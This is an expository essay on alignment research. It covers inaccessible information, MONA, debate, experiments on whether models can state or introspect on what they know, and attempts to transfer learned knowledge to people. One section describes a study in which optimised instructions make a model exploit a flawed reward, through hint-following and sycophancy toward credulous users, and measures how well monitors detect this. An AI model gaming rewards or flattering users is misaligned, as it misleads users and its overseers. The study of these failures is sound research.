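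The comparison fits a system trained only on measured results better than it fits MONA, because MONA's assessor can approve of tidying up code when experience suggests it will help later, before anyone measures the benefit. A system trained with MONA would neglect only the resources whose value the assessor doesn't recognise. How much that matters depends on the field, and Christiano expects such information to be especially important in biology, finance, cybersecurity and social engineering.

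Christiano also states the argument in terms of strategies. Suppose an AI system could use a strategy, A, to bring about an arbitrary outcome, such as making paperclips. People can compete if there is a counterpart, A*, that gains as much influence in the short term and leads to what people want in the long term. But A* is useful only if people can recognise it. If a system can predict that A leads to paperclips, but nobody can find out whether A* leads to human flourishing, people must either learn to obtain that information or make sure that nobody acts on A. The harmful strategy has an advantage because people need access to one particular fact, whereas a dangerous system can pursue any long-term goal it can predict. For instance, a system that has learned to predict its reward over 50 minutes might also be able to predict it over 50 years.

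One reader suggested judging plans by how well they would equip a person to achieve a wide range of goals, which wouldn't require knowing the person's values. Christiano agreed that a way to measure this would be progress. But nobody can directly observe how well equipped a person is either, and this standard leaves out whether people stay safe and keep reasoning soundly.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubts that access to hidden information would solve the competitive problem. Debate and amplification pursue human goals through a substitute, which is what would convince a judge in debate and what people would conclude after more thought in amplification. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can reason about paperclips directly. Kosoy expects relying on a substitute to reduce performance even if nothing exploits it. She thinks safety and performance probably trade off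 inherently, so that any method of unlocking the information would either create a new vulnerability or have some other drawback.

Her alternative is to secure a period in which people have deployed superhuman AI systems that share their goals and nobody has deployed transformative systems that don't. People would use that time to build a defence against later dangerous systems. They would need some way to keep dangerous systems from appearing first, but they would not have to match every rival forever.

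In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint argues for building AI by design rather than search. He compares machine learning to a chopstick factory in which one department makes chopsticks of every shape and another only sends back scores. Engineers normally design things and can explain why the design should work. If they could design an AI system this way, they might not have to choose between trusting its hidden knowledge and forbidding the system to use it. But a reader who works on such designs replied that a system with a fully understood learning algorithm becomes partly opaque again as soon as it reads a book, and that the problem of inaccessible information remains. Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves become designers and narrow the gap between design and search. He would switch to working on design if safe search came to look hopeless.

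### How large a loss would matter

The dispute depends on how much performance agents would lose on long, competitive tasks if they were restricted to actions people understand, which none of these experiments measured. The language models in the MONA tests took only two steps, and the longer tasks took place on small grids. Supporters of restriction would have to compare restricted and unrestricted agents on long, competitive tasks, with realistic assessors, and include drawbacks that appear only later. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could accept a method that set its systems back by six months, but not one that set them back by two years. It could accept a larger setback if every leading developer adopted the same restriction.

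Christiano's side would have to show that a large gap remains after assessors get the best available explanations, and that this gap affects the resources that decide who wins. A thousand moves like Move 37 might matter little if people could understand each one after an hour's explanation. Under Kosoy's plan, the restricted systems would have to stay ahead only until the defences were ready, so she would need to estimate how long the defences would take.

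## How much models know that they cannot put into words

Christiano's worry about restricted systems assumes that models know a great deal that they cannot explain. Testing this requires measuring both how well a model performs a task and how well it can explain what it relies on to do so. If its explanations fall short of its performance, the model may be unable to state what it knows, its developers may never have trained it to, or it may be giving a plausible explanation instead of the real one. More training could help a model that has had no practice at explaining, but it might only make a plausible explanation more convincing.

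### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Debate needs critics that can both detect that something is wrong and point to what it is. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared these two abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to summarise some aspect of a passage, say whether a summary was flawed, and write a critique of it. The same model did all three tasks, so it should have been able to use whatever it knew when detecting flaws to write critiques as well.

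The team then used each ability to choose between two summaries by the same model. To test detection, it kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To test critique, the model criticised both summaries, people judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and the team kept the summary with the less serious ones. Using detection led to better summaries, and its advantage stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. Detection also did better on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, but critique did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have narrowed in the stronger models.

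The puzzle is informative because flaws in its solutions are easy to express. A wrong solution breaks at least one of several short conditions, and the critic only has to say which. A model that detects the error but names the wrong condition has therefore failed to locate the flaw, not to put it into words. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has much the same problem.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged some summaries by recognising the style of a particular human writer whose summaries tended to be worse, without knowing what was wrong with the one it was judging. Human checking helps the critique scores, because the model can guess at a flaw and let a person check the guess. The models learned to write critiques only by imitating people, so reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

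The results for debate are mixed. People who saw models' critiques found about 50% more flaws, but the models still seemed to know about flaws they didn't mention. Prover-estimator debate depends less on critique, because the estimator can express a suspicion as a probability.

### Stating a rule

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) chose rules that anyone could state in a short sentence, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Each model saw strings of words labelled true or false and then labelled a new one. In a separate test, it had to state the rule. The researchers scored each model on the three rules it applied best.

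| Model | Ordinary strings labelled correctly | Altered strings labelled correctly | Rule stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 72% |

The alterations to the strings, such as misspellings, tested whether the model was applying something close to the intended rule. GPT-4's result does not show that it can observe its own processing, because it could have worked out the rule from the labelled examples in its prompt, as a person would.

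The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten rules. It then failed to state the rule in any of 200 tests. They trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule, and it still scored 0% on seven of the ten. After similar training, it scored above chance on nine rules when it only had to choose between two statements. Its failure to state the rules looks more like inability than lack of practice, but the training used only 500 examples and covered very few rules.

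The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that, for a fixed set of easy rules, the gap between what models know and what they can put into words shrinks. The total amount of unstated knowledge may not shrink, because stronger models also learn more complicated patterns. The summaries were a tougher test because each model had to criticise its own work, and the gap there did not close.

A model may also do well without having a rule to state. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested language models on text games with hidden rules. Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was weaker than for people (0.54 versus 0.85). Some models may have succeeded by recalling similar examples. If so, asking them for their rule would get either no answer or a made-up one.

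Learning the prior can tolerate such failures better than debate or direct reporting because it doesn't need a model to describe the rule it already follows. It searches for background material that helps people make predictions, much as prompt optimisation searches for useful instructions.

### Facts that no training example stated

Models can sometimes state what they have learned from data without being trained to state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". Each place was at least 2,000 kilometres from every known city used. After training on about 5,000 distances for each place, the model named the real city, such as Paris, 56% of the time, although no training example had named it or asked what it was.

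The researchers also put up to 200 of these examples in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned, and that model essentially failed. They concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the location during training, rather than remembering the distances and working out the location when asked.

In another task, the researchers gave the model inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random names. It could write definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. When the researchers mixed two functions and named neither, the model was poor at identifying the pair, but still beat the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both.

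This result is encouraging for learning the prior, because the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" replaces thousands of measurements, and anyone with a map can use it to predict more. It also supports the hope that a model can report directly what it has learned. But the model already knew the word "Paris" and a lot about the city, so the experiment provides little evidence about patterns for which neither people nor models have a concept.

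Debate benefits less, because if an opponent insisted that the city was Brussels, the model could produce the distances again, but a judge couldn't tell whether to believe them without checking the training data.

### Reporting the reasons for a decision

A model that has learned to make decisions may be able to describe how it makes them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to take risks could report that they were risk-seeking. But learning to take risks might also teach a model to call itself risk-seeking without examining its own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues wanted more detailed reports that a model couldn't produce by guessing.

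The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. A random number from −100 to 100 set how much he cared about each feature, so he was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the numbers. They then used the models' new choices to estimate how much weight the models actually gave each feature. They asked the models for these weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't look back at their choices.

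| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Invented preferences, reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Invented preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

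The original models show that common sense alone helps very little. To give the models practice in reporting, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. Their reports improved, so part of the initial gap came from lack of training. The improvement also carried over to decisions the researchers had taught the models nothing about. The highest correlation anyone has measured in people is about 0.80.

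A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also didn't test whether the models were examining their decision process. Learning the choices may have taught them to give accurate reports as a side effect.

This result is better for direct reporting than the human-simulator argument might suggest, because the reports matched preferences that no person would have guessed. But the researchers knew the true weights and could train on them, whereas nobody could supply true labels for the cases that matter most in the vault.

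### Knowledge in the wrong place

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the task with Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned the choices, with correlations of about 0.9 between the weights they used and the intended ones. Only the largest came to report its weights accurately, without any training in reporting and long after it had learned to choose well. After 1,000 steps, its choices scored 0.82 and its reports 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83.

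These results show that the gap can close with scale or with more training on the task itself. Testing too early can be misleading, since someone who stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the model could not state its preferences. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative scores, so they tended to report the opposite of what they did. The researchers have no explanation for this.

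A network processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues found that the large model's learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier during training. They suspect that a model can report its preferences only if they are available before the layers that turn information into words. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which could not report its preferences when all 40 of its layers were trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. So at least part of the model's difficulty was in accessing its preferences, rather than in lacking the words for them.

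The team also looked for a sign that a report and a decision came from the same source. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. Across 32 pairs of models, the similarity averaged 0.34 in those that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. People can use this test without understanding the report, so it is attractive for questions they can't check. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about judging systems by their behaviour doesn't apply to the test, because it uses the model's internals. But the two groups' scores overlap too much for the test to certify a single model, and the team notes that a model with low similarity could be making up a report that happens to be correct.

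### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and asked it whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The researchers chose the questions so that about half the answers would change, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. By default, it gave a plausible explanation in which the hint had no effect.

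Qwen gave a fully correct account of its behaviour in 8.9% of cases before training and in 83.4% after training on examples. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, received the same training about Qwen's behaviour and reached 58.1%. The 25-point difference suggests that Qwen used some information about itself that Llama didn't have.

That information need not include the reasons for its behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. A model could do this by working out internally what it would answer and then describing the result. Qwen could handle the hints the same way, by answering the question as if the hint were absent.

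Li and colleagues also asked about processes inside the network. They replaced some of Qwen's internal activity with activity from a different sentence and trained Qwen to predict the effect on its own output. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama and 5% for Qwen without training. All the training answers came from experiments on the network, so this method requires researchers to already have a way to find the correct answers for a sample of questions.

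A model trained to explain its own behaviour might only be imitating its training examples. Guo, Ruis and colleagues tested this in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour. The training also changed how the model behaved, though a penalty kept its behaviour from drifting far. A model that had only memorised its examples would have described the old behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on how a story was framed, and 63% for refusals.

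The model could also explain behaviour that none of its training explanations described. During the same training, the researchers taught it to answer questions made of nonsense words and gave it no explanations for them. It correctly described how hints affected its answers to these questions 90.5% of the time. But the method has limits that matter for supervising stronger models. Without the penalty on drift, the explanations fitted the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Accuracy collapsed when fewer than about 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour. Each model also learned to explain only one narrow kind of influence.

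These are the most favourable results so far for the view that models can report what they know. An assessor in a restricted system could also approve more actions if the model described its reasons accurately. The results don't show what happens when people make systematic mistakes, which a model could learn to reproduce along with the correct explanations.

### Accurate reports without self-knowledge

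In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that some apparent successes at introspection require no access to a model's internal state. In one earlier experiment, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input text and did at least as well as the models. When they changed the labels so that the text no longer predicted them, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than always giving the most common label.

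They also re-examined a finding by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that Claude models could sometimes notice when an experimenter had inserted a concept into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model towards the concept. Four openly available models often reported an insertion anyway, even after instructions to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have noticed that something was unusual, but not what had caused it. (Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude models.)

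Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words can fail in the same way. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared two such methods with a model that saw only the original input, and the methods did no better even though they also had access to the internal activity. On those tests, an accurate description could therefore have come from the input text rather than the internal activity. A tool that relies on its input in this way would give the vault's owner little protection against faked footage.

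Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett and colleagues' random weights rule out guessing from the input. It is still uncertain whether the models inspected their decisions or had stored a description of themselves. A stored description would be enough for many purposes if it stayed accurate when the model changed, and the experiments with fixed explanations suggest that it sometimes can.

### How much written criteria miss

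These tests mostly cover preferences or rules that researchers had planted and could state in advance. The gap may be larger in ordinary use. *Structured but Silent* (2026) examined whether Llama 3.1 8B knew which capabilities a query called for. In 29.6% of 920 queries, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) gave all three required labels correctly while the model's own answer was wrong. The reverse happened in 3.6%. The difference may reflect unstated knowledge, or it may arise because the probe had learned from labelled data while the model had only four examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning the model to answer might close much of the gap. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

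*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on a much larger scale, using 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts. The 42 tasks included predicting which stories readers would like and which academic papers would be cited. One model learned directly from the texts and judgements. Another was given only each text's scores on written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud, and on checks that a program could run.

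For stories on Reddit, the model that used criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 60.7% of the time with eight criteria and 66.5% with 144, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of criteria would raise this only to about 66.8%. The model trained directly on the stories reached 79%, but they estimate that removing every irrelevant clue would lower this to about 73%.

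Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable part of people's preferences in coding, mathematics, law and journalism overall, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. On individual tasks, they missed as much as 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Using better models to apply the criteria hardly helped. The researchers estimate that even applying them perfectly would improve the rankings by at most about three percentage points.

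They say only that they have ruled out several other explanations for the remainder, and don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. A better method might still put more of it into words, because the criteria came from methods that search for useful descriptions, not from the trained model's account of itself. For learning the prior, the results suggest that a list of criteria would leave out much in some fields, which strengthens the case for a richer form of Z, such as an annotated network.

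These results also suggest how much accuracy a developer might lose by allowing a system to use only stated criteria. When choosing the most cited paper from a group, the directly trained model was right about 17 percentage points more often than the one limited to criteria. The difference was about seven points for accepted answers to mathematics questions, and the directly trained model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. The developer would lose that accuracy unless people could learn to recognise the same qualities as the model. When two people compared stories and articles that the criteria had undervalued, they could often name what those texts had in common, such as novelty or a surprising twist, but found it hard to say what made a particular text novel.

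## Whether learned knowledge survives being written down

Learning the prior requires only background material that lets someone else predict as well as the network does, so the model doesn't need to be able to explain itself. Researchers can test parts of this idea by putting what a model or an expert has learned into a form others can use and measuring how much the others' performance improves.

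The experiment closest to the full scheme uses language models as both writer and reader. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved a model's performance by changing its written instructions rather than its weights.

### Improving a model by rewriting its instructions

Biddulph and Carroll used a method called GEPA, in which one model, the executor, does the tasks and a stronger model, the optimiser, edits the executor's instructions. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they tried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as optimisers. Each round has four steps.

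1. The program picks one set of instructions from a pool, which at first contains only one.
2. The executor follows these instructions on ten tasks.
3. The optimiser reads the executor's answers and the reward for each, then writes a revised version.
4. The executor repeats the ten tasks with the new version. If its average reward rises, the program tests the version on 50 other tasks and adds it to the pool.

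The program picks from the versions that did best on at least one of the 50 tasks, to avoid endlessly refining one early success. After about 1,000 scored answers, it keeps the version with the highest average. The executor's weights never change, so any lasting improvement has to come from the text.

The researchers built three settings in which the reward had a deliberate flaw.

| Setting | Task | How to exploit the reward |
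|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions. Half contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. | Follow the hint, because the reward goes to the hinted answer. |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to a simulated user who holds a false or far-fetched belief. Notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI uncritically. | Agree with trusting users and give everyone else a sensible answer. |
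| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases, then list reasons why each link might be invalid. | Leave out the criticism, because the grader reads it and may reject the links. |

The optimisers usually worked out the first exploit quickly. In one version of the task, the hint was a black square beside an option. The best instructions told the executor to choose any option with a black square and to use its subject knowledge only if no option had one. The executor then followed every hint. Its average reward was 0.89 out of 1, but it would have been 0.39 if only correct answers had counted.

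### How often the text revealed the exploit

For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same executor with reinforcement learning. This training stores what the model learns in its weights, so a monitor can only look for the exploit in the reasoning the model writes before each answer. The researchers asked GPT-5 whether the exploit behind each reward-exploiting answer appeared in the optimised instructions or, for the trained models, in the reasoning.

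Among models that often exploited the reward, the instructions revealed the exploit more reliably than the trained models' reasoning did in all three settings. The difference was largest in Word Chain. At exploit rates above 60%, GPT-5 found the exploit 93% of the time in instructions whose optimiser had been looking for exploits, and 1% of the time in the trained models' reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, when the trained models exploited the reward in at least 80% of cases, their reasoning revealed it about 45% of the time. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, that figure would have been about 75%, still clearly below the result for the instructions. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples but only 4.2% of the instructions, because a direct order is easier to classify than a passing remark.

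The comparison favours written instructions in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, so the trained models did not have to mention them. For more complicated exploits, they expect instructions to be about as revealing as reasoning. In most runs, they also told the optimiser to look for exploits, because optimisers seemed reluctant to suggest them. Without that request, only one run in nine in Targeted Sycophancy and one in nine in Word Chain reached an exploit rate above 60%. The instructions from that Word Chain run revealed the exploit 32% of the time. Optimisation can therefore produce a revealing text, but the optimiser may need to be told what kind of thing to look for.

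### Removing what people would reject

Written knowledge is also easier to edit than weights. Biddulph and Carroll described the exploit to another language model, which deleted the passages that encouraged it and kept the rest. One set of instructions for Targeted Sycophancy had told the executor to affirm trusting users' beliefs enthusiastically, but to show sceptical users sympathy, explain that there was no scientific evidence and suggest professional help. After the deletion, the useful part of what the optimiser had learned, the approach for sceptical users, applied to everyone.

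In all three settings, the deletions reduced exploitation and improved performance on what the designers wanted. The Word Chain results show how much this depended on knowing what to delete. The score in the table averages two measures: the quality of the chain without its commentary, and whether the executor genuinely criticised its own work.

| Word Chain instructions | Score for the intended task | Answers that exploited the reward |
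|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| After deletion, with the exploit described | 0.49 | 25% |
| After deletion, with only a general definition of exploiting | 0.41 | 43% |

With only the general definition, the editing model left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". Its input did not include the users' messages, all of which asked for criticism, so nothing in it made the instruction look suspicious. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. A person judging whether background material is plausible could make the same mistake, since a sentence may look harmless to someone who doesn't know how the model will use it.

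Long instructions also contain a lot of unnecessary text. The researchers could usually cut them to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter versions still revealed the exploit. The best Word Chain instructions shrank from 1,787 characters to 663 with no loss of reward. Shorter instructions are easier to read, and they give readers better reason to think that each remaining sentence matters.

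### Where written instructions fell short

In two of the three settings, no set of instructions fully matched reinforcement learning. The comparison was uneven, because reinforcement learning used roughly 20 to 160 times as many answers from the executor. But the shortfall matters for learning the prior, which has to perform about as well as a network trained directly on the data.

Some of the shortfall came from the optimiser's search. When Biddulph and Carroll showed the optimiser answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, it was able to write down more of the winning strategy, and the final reward in Word Chain rose by 0.18 on average. Adding the trained model's reasoning brought no significant further gain in any setting. GEPA can also fail badly from a poor starting point. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA defective initial instructions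 for a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

A reader may also fail to use knowledge that has been written down correctly. One kind of hint was an earlier conversation in which the model had given a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for repeating it. The optimised instructions explained this, but the user told the executor not to anchor on its previous response, and the executor often obeyed the user. When the researchers deleted that sentence from the user's message, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

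The remainder may be knowledge that is hard to express in a single text of manageable length. The experiment can't separate that difficulty from weaknesses in the search and the reader, so it doesn't establish how much a better method could recover. Biddulph and Carroll expect developers will need to combine written knowledge with knowledge stored in weights.

### How the experiment differs from learning the prior

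Nobody scored the instructions for plausibility during the search. The optimiser was told to prefer short instructions that would help with many tasks, but a good exploit is also short and widely useful. Human plausibility scores might not have kept the exploits out either. The black-square rule determines the rewarded answer to half of the questions, so with enough data it would be selected despite a low prior, as the snow rule was. Deleting a passage after the search removes it however much data supports it, but someone has to recognise which passages to delete.

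A language model also stood in for the human reader, and the search records only what its reader needs to be told. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticised its own work whatever its instructions were, so the instructions did not need to mention the exploit. With a human reader, the material could leave out only what people already do or believe. It might therefore omit their systematic mistakes, but it could not rely on a model's hidden habits to supply missing information.

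When the reader is a model, instructions can also work even if people cannot understand them. GEPA produces ordinary English because its optimiser writes ordinary English, but the reward doesn't require it. Biddulph and Carroll cite earlier work in which an automated search directly over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, found prompts that were effective but illegible. Such a prompt would score badly in learning the prior, because people could not use it to make better predictions. This protection would weaken if the model that imitates those people began responding to text they would find meaningless, which is one reason to keep collecting fresh human judgements.

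Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce completely unreadable instructions, but a few instructions worked indirectly. In Targeted Sycophancy, an order to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led the executor to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Calling the executor a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often. Most of these cases involved fragments that remained after the main description of the exploit was gone. The researchers think a careful reader would probably notice that such sentences look odd or unnecessary. A reader is likely to notice them in a page of instructions, but less likely to in background material the size of a library.

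### One minute of instruction about chicks

Tests on people are closer to learning the prior in one respect, since its readers would be human. The most successful test concerns chick sexing, a skill that had seemed almost impossible to explain. Professional chick sexers sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour into males and females, with more than 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) says they claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

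For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of photographs of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without finding what distinguished the sexes. Carlson circled the part that mattered in each picture. Once they knew where to look, the researchers saw that a tiny bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

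The researchers then tested 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing on 18 of these pictures. About half read a sheet that explained where to find the bump and what shapes to look for, which took around a minute. They then judged the same pictures in a different order. Five professionals with an average of 24 years of full-time work also judged the pictures.

| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected accuracy if each type were as common as in real flocks |
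|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Among 16 novices who took the test twice without the sheet, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so the sheet was responsible for the improvement. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' accuracy on each picture also rose from 0.21 to 0.82, so after instruction the two groups tended to find the same pictures difficult.

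With the sheet, the novices did better than the professionals on these pictures. The result doesn't extend to a hatchery, because the pictures showed many rare and difficult types and the professionals were not used to working from photographs. With a live chick, they can press gently on the bump to make its shape clearer. The professionals estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy on live birds, and several years to learn all the rare types and reach about 99.4%. The experiment did not test how much of that training the sheet could replace.

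The study still shows that an expert's difficulty in stating a rule is poor evidence that no short rule exists. None of the professionals recalled seeing simple diagrams in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked their work. Outsiders wrote the useful text by combining Carlson's knowledge of where to look with their own knowledge of how people see shapes. This supports the hope that motivates learning the prior, which is that a search could find an explanation the original learner could not have written.

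The sheet could be so short because its readers already knew how to recognise a convex shape and only needed to know where to look. Knowledge spread over many small clues would need a longer text, and people might be unable to combine the clues even after reading about each one.

### Telling sex from photographs of the retina

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, may provide a case of this kind. Neural networks can tell from them whether the eye belongs to a man or a woman. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists can't do this better than chance, and lists an earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million images, that scored 0.97. The score is the probability that the network, given one randomly chosen photograph from each sex, correctly tells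 which is which, so guessing would score 0.5.

The result surprised many eye specialists. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter about possible visible clues. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) took up the same task in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Other research has also found high scores, including 0.93 on photographs from UK Biobank, a large collection of British health data.

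Another team tried the task with measurements that clinicians could name, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes the team's earlier finding that women's retinas had more green and blue in the photographs, a more oval disc and one artery that ran closer to the centre of vision. A statistical formula that combined such measurements scored 0.779 for young adults.

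Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the formula recovered about 65% of the advantage of a network that scores 0.93, or 59% for one that scores 0.97. These shares are rough because the networks used other datasets with different people. The measurements also came from existing clinical knowledge, not from examining a network, so the networks may rely on something else. The formula used exact numbers, while a doctor looking at a photograph would have to estimate them and weigh them against one another. The score therefore shows how much information a list of nameable features can contain, but not how much a person could learn from it.

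### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The best evidence about knowledge passed from a network to people comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players don't use, then tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest grandmasters.

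They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the one it preferred with others that it considered worse. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse one. The researchers searched for a v that involved as few neurons as possible and satisfied

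v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step. A direction that meets this condition may represent something AlphaZero is trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things it is trying to avoid.

For each of these directions, the researchers tried to teach the concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those directions were no easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

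The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of puzzles. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and finally tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
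|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). AlphaZero would score 100% by definition, so the teaching closed about 29% of the gap. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it involved only four players. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's moves may have encouraged the players to look for strange ideas in general rather than taught them a particular concept. The researchers consider this less likely with players who routinely search for unusual moves, but the study had no comparison group to rule it out. The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut,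 Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the last stage the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The selection of concepts is a more serious limitation, because the players saw only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero had been able to learn from a few examples. Their improvement shows that people can learn some of the program's unusual knowledge, but not how much of its overall advantage they could gain.

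The method produces no written descriptions of the concepts, and the grandmasters never saw labels for them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated to the same square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The player who studied this concept got none of four answers right before studying it and two afterward. When the researchers tried to describe the concept in words, they wrote of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, which any strong player already knows to do, and they warned that their account might not capture the concept's depth.

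Background material could include worked examples like these, which may preserve knowledge that a written rule would lose, but they would be harder to judge in advance. Someone who reads that huskies look like wolves can say how believable the claim is before seeing any data. With a set of chess positions, an assessor would first have to work out what the positions have in common, which even the researchers who found them could not say exactly.

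## Whether honest answers extend to questions nobody can check

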